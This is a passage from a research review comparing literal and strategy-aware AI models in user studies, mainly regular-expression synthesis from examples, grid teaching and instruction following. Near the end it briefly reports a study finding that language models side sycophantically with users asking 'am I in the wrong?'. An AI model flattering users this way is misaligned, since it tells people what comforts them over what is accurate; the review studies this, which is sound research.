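The earlier version also gives some evidence on whether participants were steering. Before the search began, they had rated how relevant every word was to every other on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers used these ratings to generate the answers each person would have given if she had simply reported her opinion. These produced a lower score than live answers to either system. Peltola and colleagues took this as a sign that people changed their answers during the interaction.

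They probably did, but not necessarily by steering. A person who has just seen five unrelated words may honestly call a sixth one relevant because it is the best so far. The comparison also depends on how one turns a rating of 40 into a yes or a no, which participants decided for themselves when they answered live.

### A mixture can help for other reasons

The mixture system might have done better even if nobody had steered. It measured relevance with Word2Vec, and participants may associate words differently. Suppose the target is "coffee" and a participant honestly says yes to "morning", which Word2Vec scores as almost unrelated. The literal system might give that yes a probability of 2% if the target is "coffee" and 98% if it is "evening". That one honest answer would then multiply the odds of "evening" over "coffee" by 49.

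Suppose the strategic model gives yes and no equal probability, as it does when the answer would barely affect the next question. With equal weight on both models, the probability of a yes becomes 26% for "coffee" and 74% for "evening". The answer now counts against the true target by less than 3 to 1, and a few more questions can correct the error. The strategic half of the mixture helps by making the system less confident, without interpreting anything the user did on purpose.

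The experiment can't separate this benefit from that of a better understanding of strategy. It also had no assistant that always assumed a strategic user and no group told to answer each question at face value, so it doesn't measure how much a purely strategy-aware assistant would lose with literal users. Milli and Dragan's data do cover that question.

### Where the two experiments differ

| | Grid | Word search |
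|---|---|---|
| People | 58 recruited online, half of them teaching | 10 students and researchers, all helping the system |
| Whom they were teaching | Another person | The system itself |
| What they saw of the learner | Nothing | Its next question after every answer |
| Behaviour recorded | 8 routes each | 300 answers to each system |
| Assistants | Literal, strategy-aware, mixture | Literal, mixture |
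| Weight in the mixture | The same for everyone | Learned from the user's answers |
| Score | Best guess exactly right | Total relevance of the words asked about |

The results conflict only on the mixture, which both studies tested and which helped in one but not the other. The grid results don't support a robot that always assumes teaching, and Peltola and colleagues never tried such an assistant with people.

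Live feedback is a plausible reason. Someone who answers 300 questions can notice that a yes to one word brings more words like it, and can use this in later rounds. The people on the grid got no such feedback. They were also addressing another person, and may have used signals that a person would grasp, while the strategy-aware robot assumed that they were teaching a literal robot. Both papers stress the importance of users understanding the system. Peltola and colleagues argue that predictable systems are easier to steer and therefore easier to equip with an accurate user model. Milli and Dragan suggest that simpler robots may be better because people can teach them more easily.

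Feedback also changes what the comparison measures. On the grid, both robots interpreted the same routes, so any difference in their results came from interpretation. In the word search, each system chose its own questions, which may have affected how people answered. The mixture system could therefore have won by asking better questions or getting better answers, as well as by interpreting answers better.

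Another likely cause is how each system set its mixing weight. The system in the word search could estimate how strategic its user was from up to 15 answers per round, whereas Milli and Dragan's mixture robot used one value for everyone. Their introduction describes the repair as estimating how pedagogic each person is, but their results describe a single shared value. A single route might not have been enough to estimate a value for each person anyway. The unsure observer tested by Ho and colleagues rated the teaching group's routes as more deliberate than the other group's, but the estimated difference in its belief was only 0.09.

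Sample size is a weaker explanation for these results. In the word search, chance alone would rarely produce such a consistent advantage, though ten people are too few to show that it holds for users in general, particularly since all ten came from a university and may have been quicker than most to see how the system worked. On the grid, the sample is large enough to make a big advantage for the strategy-aware robot unlikely, but too small to rule out a modest one. A lack of room for improvement can't explain the grid result either, because with simulated teachers the strategy-aware robot beat the literal one by more than ten percentage points.

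### Telling the explanations apart

Some of these questions can be answered without new participants. Ho and colleagues have published their data and code, so anyone can score the robots colour by colour, give both the same β, or replace the shared α with one type per person. Running the literal and mixture models on the same recorded word-search answers would separate the effect of interpreting answers from the effect of choosing questions. If participants were learning to steer, the mixture system's advantage should have grown over the twenty rounds with each system.

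Testing the role of feedback would require a new experiment. One group could teach on the grid as before, while another saw after each route which colours the robot now believed to be safe. Every robot would interpret every route. If the strategy-aware robot improved relative to the others only in the group with feedback, and more so in later rounds, the original teachers' lack of practice would be the likely cause of the earlier result. Each group would have to supply about 620 routes to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points between robots that disagree on a fifth of the routes. At eight routes per person, that is 78 people, more than twice as many teachers as Milli and Dragan had.

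The most informative addition to the word search would be an assistant that mixes the literal model with a coin toss. It would tolerate odd answers as well as the mixture system does, but without modelling strategy. If it did equally well, the original advantage came from caution. If the mixture system still did better, modelling strategy would be the better explanation, especially if the participants who gained most were also the best at predicting what the system would ask next. A further group, told to answer every question at face value, would show how much users who don't steer lose with the mixture system.

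## Experiments: examples and instructions from people

People give examples and instructions only to convey what they want, so they have good reason to choose informative ones. By contrast, a person crossing a grid earns points from her route whether or not anyone learns from it. If modelling a user's strategy helps anywhere, it should help with examples and instructions. It mostly does with examples, though the literal assistants used for comparison in several experiments were weak baselines. There is less evidence that it helps with instructions.

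### Programs from examples

In *program synthesis from examples*, a user gives a computer (the *synthesizer*) a few examples of what a program should do, and it looks for a program that fits them. Her goal θ is the program she has in mind. Finding it is difficult because many programs usually fit the same few examples.

Most of the experiments use regular expressions, which are patterns that a string of characters either matches or doesn't. Pu, Vaduguru and colleagues (2024), in *Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings*, give a small example with four patterns:

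- A: a single 0;
- B: one or more 0s, then exactly one 1;
- C: exactly two 0s, then one or more 1s;
- D: one or more 0s, then any number of 1s, including none.

The user can give one of four strings. The literal synthesizer treats all the patterns that match her string as equally likely, while the strategy-aware one also asks why she chose that string:

| String | Literal synthesizer | Strategy-aware synthesizer |
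|---|---|---|
| 01 | B 50%, D 50% | B 74%, D 26% |
| 0 | A 50%, D 50% | A 82%, D 18% |
| 001 | B, C and D 33% each | C 65%, B 26%, D 9% |
| 00 | D 100% | D 100% |

The string 01 matches both B and D. A user who wanted D could have given 00 instead, which would have identified D unambiguously. Choosing 01 therefore suggests that the user wanted B.

The strategy-aware synthesizer assumes that the user picks each string with probability proportional to how strongly it would make a literal synthesizer believe in her pattern. If she wants B, the strings 01 and 001 would produce beliefs of 1/2 and 1/3, so she picks 01 with probability (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 60%. If she wants D, the four strings would produce beliefs of 1/2, 1/2, 1/3 and 1, so she picks 01 with probability 21%. Bayes' rule then gives B a probability of 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.21), or 74%. This is the model of conversation that Zaslavsky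 and colleagues analysed, known as *rational speech acts*, with its carefulness parameter α set to 1. When the user adds another example, the synthesizer discards the patterns that don't match it and repeats the calculation with the rest.

### A green robot and a blue one

Researchers first tried this method in 2020, on a set of 17,976 programs that draw patterns on a grid. The 48 participants needed fewer examples with the strategy-aware synthesizer than with the literal one. *The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis* (Vaithilingam, Pu and Glassman, 2023) reports a later, more detailed study of 30 people, nearly all graduate students.

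Each participant saw a target pattern, drawn from a set of 350, and typed in strings until the synthesizer guessed it or they gave up. After each string, they saw the synthesizer's current best guess. They did this for four patterns with each of the two synthesizers, which they knew only as a green robot and a blue robot. All participants could give strings that match the target, and half could also give counterexamples, which are strings that don't match.

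| Patterns communicated | Literal synthesizer | Strategy-aware synthesizer |
|---|---|---|
| Matching strings only | 29 of 60 | 57 of 60 |
| Counterexamples allowed | 58 of 60 | 59 of 60 |

The small example explains the gap in the top row. Every string that matches B also matches D, so when the user wants B, matching strings alone can never rule out D, and the literal synthesizer picks between the two at random. A single counterexample, "00 doesn't match", rules out D.

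Letting participants say "not that" directly made the literal synthesizer almost as successful as the strategy-aware one, but it still took more effort to use. Participants gave it a median of five examples per task, compared with two for the strategy-aware one, and the difference held in both versions of the interface. They also found counterexamples mentally taxing and turned to them sooner with the literal synthesizer. Of the 30 participants, 26 preferred the strategy-aware synthesizer.

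### What the literal synthesizer leaves out

The literal synthesizer in this study is more naive than the literal assistants in earlier sections, because it has no model of how a user picks her strings. The natural literal user here picks at random from the strings that match the pattern she wants. She gives 01 half the time if she wants B, which matches only two of the four strings, and a quarter of the time if she wants D, which matches all four. An assistant that assumes such a user would put B at 2/3 after seeing 01. It would favour the narrower pattern without assuming that she was trying to be informative.

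Equal odds for B and D would be right only if the string didn't depend on what she wanted, for example if the computer had drawn it from a list and she had then said whether it matched.

A new calculation for the four patterns shows how much this matters. Suppose that each is equally likely to be the target, the user gives one string, and the synthesizer names its most probable pattern, breaking ties at random:

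| Share of correct guesses | Equal odds | Assumes random matching strings | Strategy-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| User gives a random matching string | 46% | 69% | 69% |
| User chooses informatively | 49% | 76% | 76% |

In this example, the strategy-aware synthesizer beats the equal-odds one by 23 points even when the user has no strategy. It does no better than an assistant with a proper model of the literal user, because the two always make the same guess, though their guesses can differ with larger sets of programs. Vaithilingam and colleagues measured an improvement over an equal-odds synthesizer, which doesn't by itself show that modelling strategy caused the improvement.

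### Making the calculation affordable

Vaithilingam and colleagues used only 350 patterns because the full calculation is slow. Its running time grows with the square of the number of programs, so ten times as many programs take about 100 times as long. Pu and colleagues replace this calculation with a single ranking of all the programs, computed in advance.

For one example, they prove that such a ranking loses nothing. The reason is visible in the small table. The chance that a user gives a certain string is

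(1 / number of patterns that match the string) ÷ (the sum of that quantity over all the strings her pattern matches)

The first part is the same for every pattern that matches the string she gave, so only the second part affects how those patterns rank, and it doesn't depend on the string. For A, B, C and D the sums are 1/2, 5/6, 1/3 and 7/3, and a smaller sum means a higher rank. The synthesizer can therefore store the order C, A, B, D, cross out the patterns that don't match the string, and choose the first one left. It behaves like a literal synthesizer that starts with C as the most likely pattern and D as the least likely.

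So for a single example, a designer can get every benefit of modelling the user's strategy from well-chosen starting beliefs. With several examples this can fail, because one sequence may favour B over D and another D over B. Pu and colleagues therefore use an approximation. They let a simulated informative user describe each program to the slow synthesizer, record how the synthesizer ranks the candidates after each example, and merge those rankings into one. They tried merging them by swapping out-of-order pairs until the order stabilises, and by training a small neural network to score each program. With either method, the result runs more than 100 times faster than the full calculation.

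They tested the swapped list with eight people from their own institution on a set of 3,500 patterns, too many for the slow method to handle live. Participants communicated 30 of 32 patterns to the ranked synthesizer and 21 of 32 to the literal one, which again used equal odds.

A second test replayed the examples that people had typed in the two earlier studies. Every synthesizer received the same examples in the same order, so the comparison isolates interpretation, which the word-search experiment could not do:

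| Recorded examples | Literal | Strategy-aware | Ranking by swaps | Ranking by network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions, given to the literal synthesizer | 28% | 88% | 82% | 35% |
| Regular expressions, given to the strategy-aware one | 13% | 82% | 68% | 28% |
| Grid drawings, given to the literal synthesizer | 64% | 75% | 72% | 78% |
| Grid drawings, given to the strategy-aware one | 15% | 92% | 50% | 87% |

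The rows with examples given to the strategy-aware synthesizer are biased in its favour, because people stopped as soon as it guessed right, which often left the literal synthesizer with too few examples. The other two rows favour the literal synthesizer, since those participants chose each new example in response to its mistakes. The strategy-aware synthesizer still does better in both, by 60 points with regular expressions and 11 with grid drawings. Those figures are fairer, though they still compare it only with the equal-odds synthesizer. The fast rankings are also less dependable than the speed-up suggests, because each way of merging did well in one domain and clearly worse in the other.

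### A stronger opponent

Vaduguru, Fried and Pu (2023) come closer to a fair test in *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers*. Their synthesizers are neural networks that handle a realistic language of regular expressions, with letters and digits. They trained the literal synthesizer on 300,000 sets of randomly generated examples, each set paired with the pattern behind it. About half the strings in those sets were drawn from strings that match the pattern. A network trained this way should learn that a narrow pattern explains a matching string better than a broad one does, as a proper literal assistant would.

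Their strategy-aware synthesizer, PraX, starts as a copy of the literal one and then learns from informative examples chosen by a second network, which plays the user. For each pattern, the user network proposes several strings, and the synthesizer proposes other patterns that the user might mean. A small table like the one above is then used to choose the string that best distinguishes the target from the other patterns. Both networks train on the chosen examples, and the process repeats. The version in the user study had gone through five rounds of 1,024 patterns each.

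A third synthesizer also started as a copy of the literal one, and was then trained on 400 sets of examples that participants had written to explain a pattern to another person.

Eleven people then described 340 patterns, with up to ten examples for each:

| Synthesizer | Patterns communicated | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 43% | 5 points |
| Trained on people's examples | 59% | 5 points |
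| PraX | 66% | 4 points |

In one session a participant gave the string "4AAAAAAAAAAAAAAA". The literal network guessed a 4 followed by one or more As. PraX correctly guessed a 4 followed by at least two, presumably because a participant whose pattern allowed a single A would have shown "4A".

The lead of 23 points over the literal network is several times its standard error. Some of it could come from extra training, which the literal network didn't receive. But the method still improved accuracy on examples written by people when Vaduguru and colleagues applied it to a literal network trained for three times as long. This makes their result the best evidence so far that assuming the user is informative helps with real people.

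The synthesizer trained on people's examples was given no theory of how users choose, yet the difference between it and PraX is within the margin of error. An assistant can apparently learn its users' strategy from a few hundred records of people trying to be clear. Because they had the theory, Vaduguru and colleagues didn't need to collect those records, apart from 40 sets that they used to decide which round of training to keep.

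### Comments and instructions

Words leave more to interpretation than strings of digits. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020) studies a learner that must work out what is valuable from a teacher's comments. A literal version of this learner detects whether a comment is positive or negative and applies that judgement to whatever the comment mentions. If the teacher just says "pink circles", the literal learner finds no sentiment to apply.

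The "pragmatic" version adds two rules. The first treats a neutral mention as praise, since teachers in the study often named a good thing without calling it good. The second lowers the value given to every feature the teacher leaves out, on the assumption that she would have mentioned anything important. The researchers chose the size of this reduction by trying a range of values.

These rules come from the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of conversation. The learner applies them without reasoning about what the teacher expects it to infer, so it is strategy-aware only in a loose sense. The second rule carries the same risk as the robot's inference about the grass, because a teacher who says nothing about blue squares may not have got to them yet.

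CLIPS, from *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024), is the closest counterpart to the assistance games of earlier sections. It infers the user's goal from her actions and words together. A language model estimates how likely her words would be under each possible goal, and a planning model does the same for her actions. Suppose there are three keys in the room, and she says "get the key" while walking towards a red door. Her words alone don't identify the key she wants, but the direction she is walking does.

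The researchers tested CLIPS on a grid of doors and keys and in a simulated home. The comparison systems included a language model that followed instructions literally, the image-reading model GPT-4V, and a version of goal inference that ignored words. CLIPS identified goals much more accurately than all of these, and its conclusions correlated strongly with human raters' judgements. Its advantage over the literal instruction follower doesn't measure the value of modelling strategy, because CLIPS also uses the user's actions, which the literal system ignores. CLIPS would therefore have an advantage even with a user who never thought about how the assistant would interpret her words.

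### Assistants built on language models

Most people who instruct an AI assistant today are using a large language model. The synthesis experiments tested only one, GPT-3.5, and it recovered just 7% of the patterns from examples that people had given to the other systems. This test dates from 2023 and indicates little about current models.

Such models learn from text by people who chose their words for a reader. Even without an explicit model of the user, they may therefore pick up some of the habits that the synthesizer learned from people's examples. A designer would want to know whether adding one improves the assistant.

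Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested a related addition with 68 people. Each person ran a simulated burger kitchen with an agent based on GPT-4o mini. The agent had a "theory of mind" module that was switched on in only some games. The module reviewed the game so far and wrote a short description of the person's habits and plans, with advice on how to adapt. The four groups of participants differed in who could send messages to whom.

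The module had no significant effect on the team's score, but it made people feel that the agent understood them better. Teams in which both sides could send messages scored lower than the others, and most participants found messages a burden in a timed game.

The test gave the module little opportunity to help. It ran only once every 75 steps in a 500-step game, or about six times. One of its descriptions included advice to concentrate on urgent orders, which the agent did by default. The module was told to consider why the person had sent a message, but people could communicate only by pressing one of 11 buttons, such as one to say that the team needed beef. They couldn't choose their words for effect, so the result doesn't bear directly on an assistant that models such choices. It does show that people can feel better understood without getting better results, which is a reason not to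 judge these assistants by user satisfaction alone.

*Beyond Words* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether assistants can help users who are mistaken about their situation. For instance, a user who keeps checking a correct setting probably believes it is causing her problem. The benchmark has 390 such cases, covering software, teaching, personal preferences and cultural differences. The assistant has to work out what the user wrongly believes and solve the real problem. The 11 language models tested often failed to find the source of the misunderstanding. They did considerably better when told what the user really believed, and failed systematically when given beliefs that didn't match the user's.

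Earlier sections found the same pattern of gain and loss for models of strategy, but the users here aren't strategic. A language model generated them, and in the formal definition their choices are noisily rational, with the value of each action averaged over their mistaken beliefs. In this report's terms, they are literal users with false beliefs about the world.

A language model may also read too much into a question and guess the wrong motive behind it. In *Verbalizing LLMs’ assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) note that models tend to side with a user who asks "am I in the wrong?". They hypothesize that the models underestimate how often such users want information and overestimate how often they want comfort.

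None of these three studies compares a language-model assistant that allows for users who choose their words for effect with one that takes the words at face value. For example, a user may call herself a beginner to get a slower explanation, or describe a dispute as a friend's to get a franker opinion. Both assistants would give the self-described beginner the slower explanation, but the literal one might go on underrating what she knows in later conversations.

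### Why examples favour the strategy-aware assistant

Modelling people's strategy did not help a robot on the grid of coloured tiles, even when the people were trying to teach it. In program synthesis, modelling the user's strategy did well in every user study. Weak baselines explain part of this difference, but the results of Vaduguru and colleagues suggest that they don't explain all of it.

One difference is that users of the synthesizer can correct a wrong guess, while the teachers on the grid had no chance to correct the robot. The strategy-aware synthesizer ranks some programs lower but never rules out one that fits the examples. If a user wants pattern D and carelessly gives 01, the synthesizer guesses B, she sees that the guess is wrong, and she corrects it with one more example, 00. The synthesis studies also count a task as a success whenever the right program comes up before the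 user stops, so a wrong guess along the way barely affects the success rate.

There are also fewer ways for the synthesizer to model the user wrongly. A teacher on the grid had to balance informing the robot against collecting points on her own route, and a robot could misjudge that balance at every step. A user gets no reward for a string of 0s and 1s itself, so the synthesizer needs only a rough idea of which strings are more informative than others.

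Finally, the studies left out the users who would do worst with a strategy-aware synthesizer. Every participant received a target and instructions to get it across. In ordinary use, someone who wants a pattern for phone numbers may paste in the first three from her contact list. If all three share an area code, a synthesizer that treats them as carefully chosen will infer that she wants only numbers from that area. A literal assistant could make the same mistake if it treated them as random samples of what she wants, but the examples would then be weaker evidence for that conclusion. The experiments therefore measure only the gain from modelling strategy, while the loss is also needed to calculate what share of users must be strategic for the modelling to break even.
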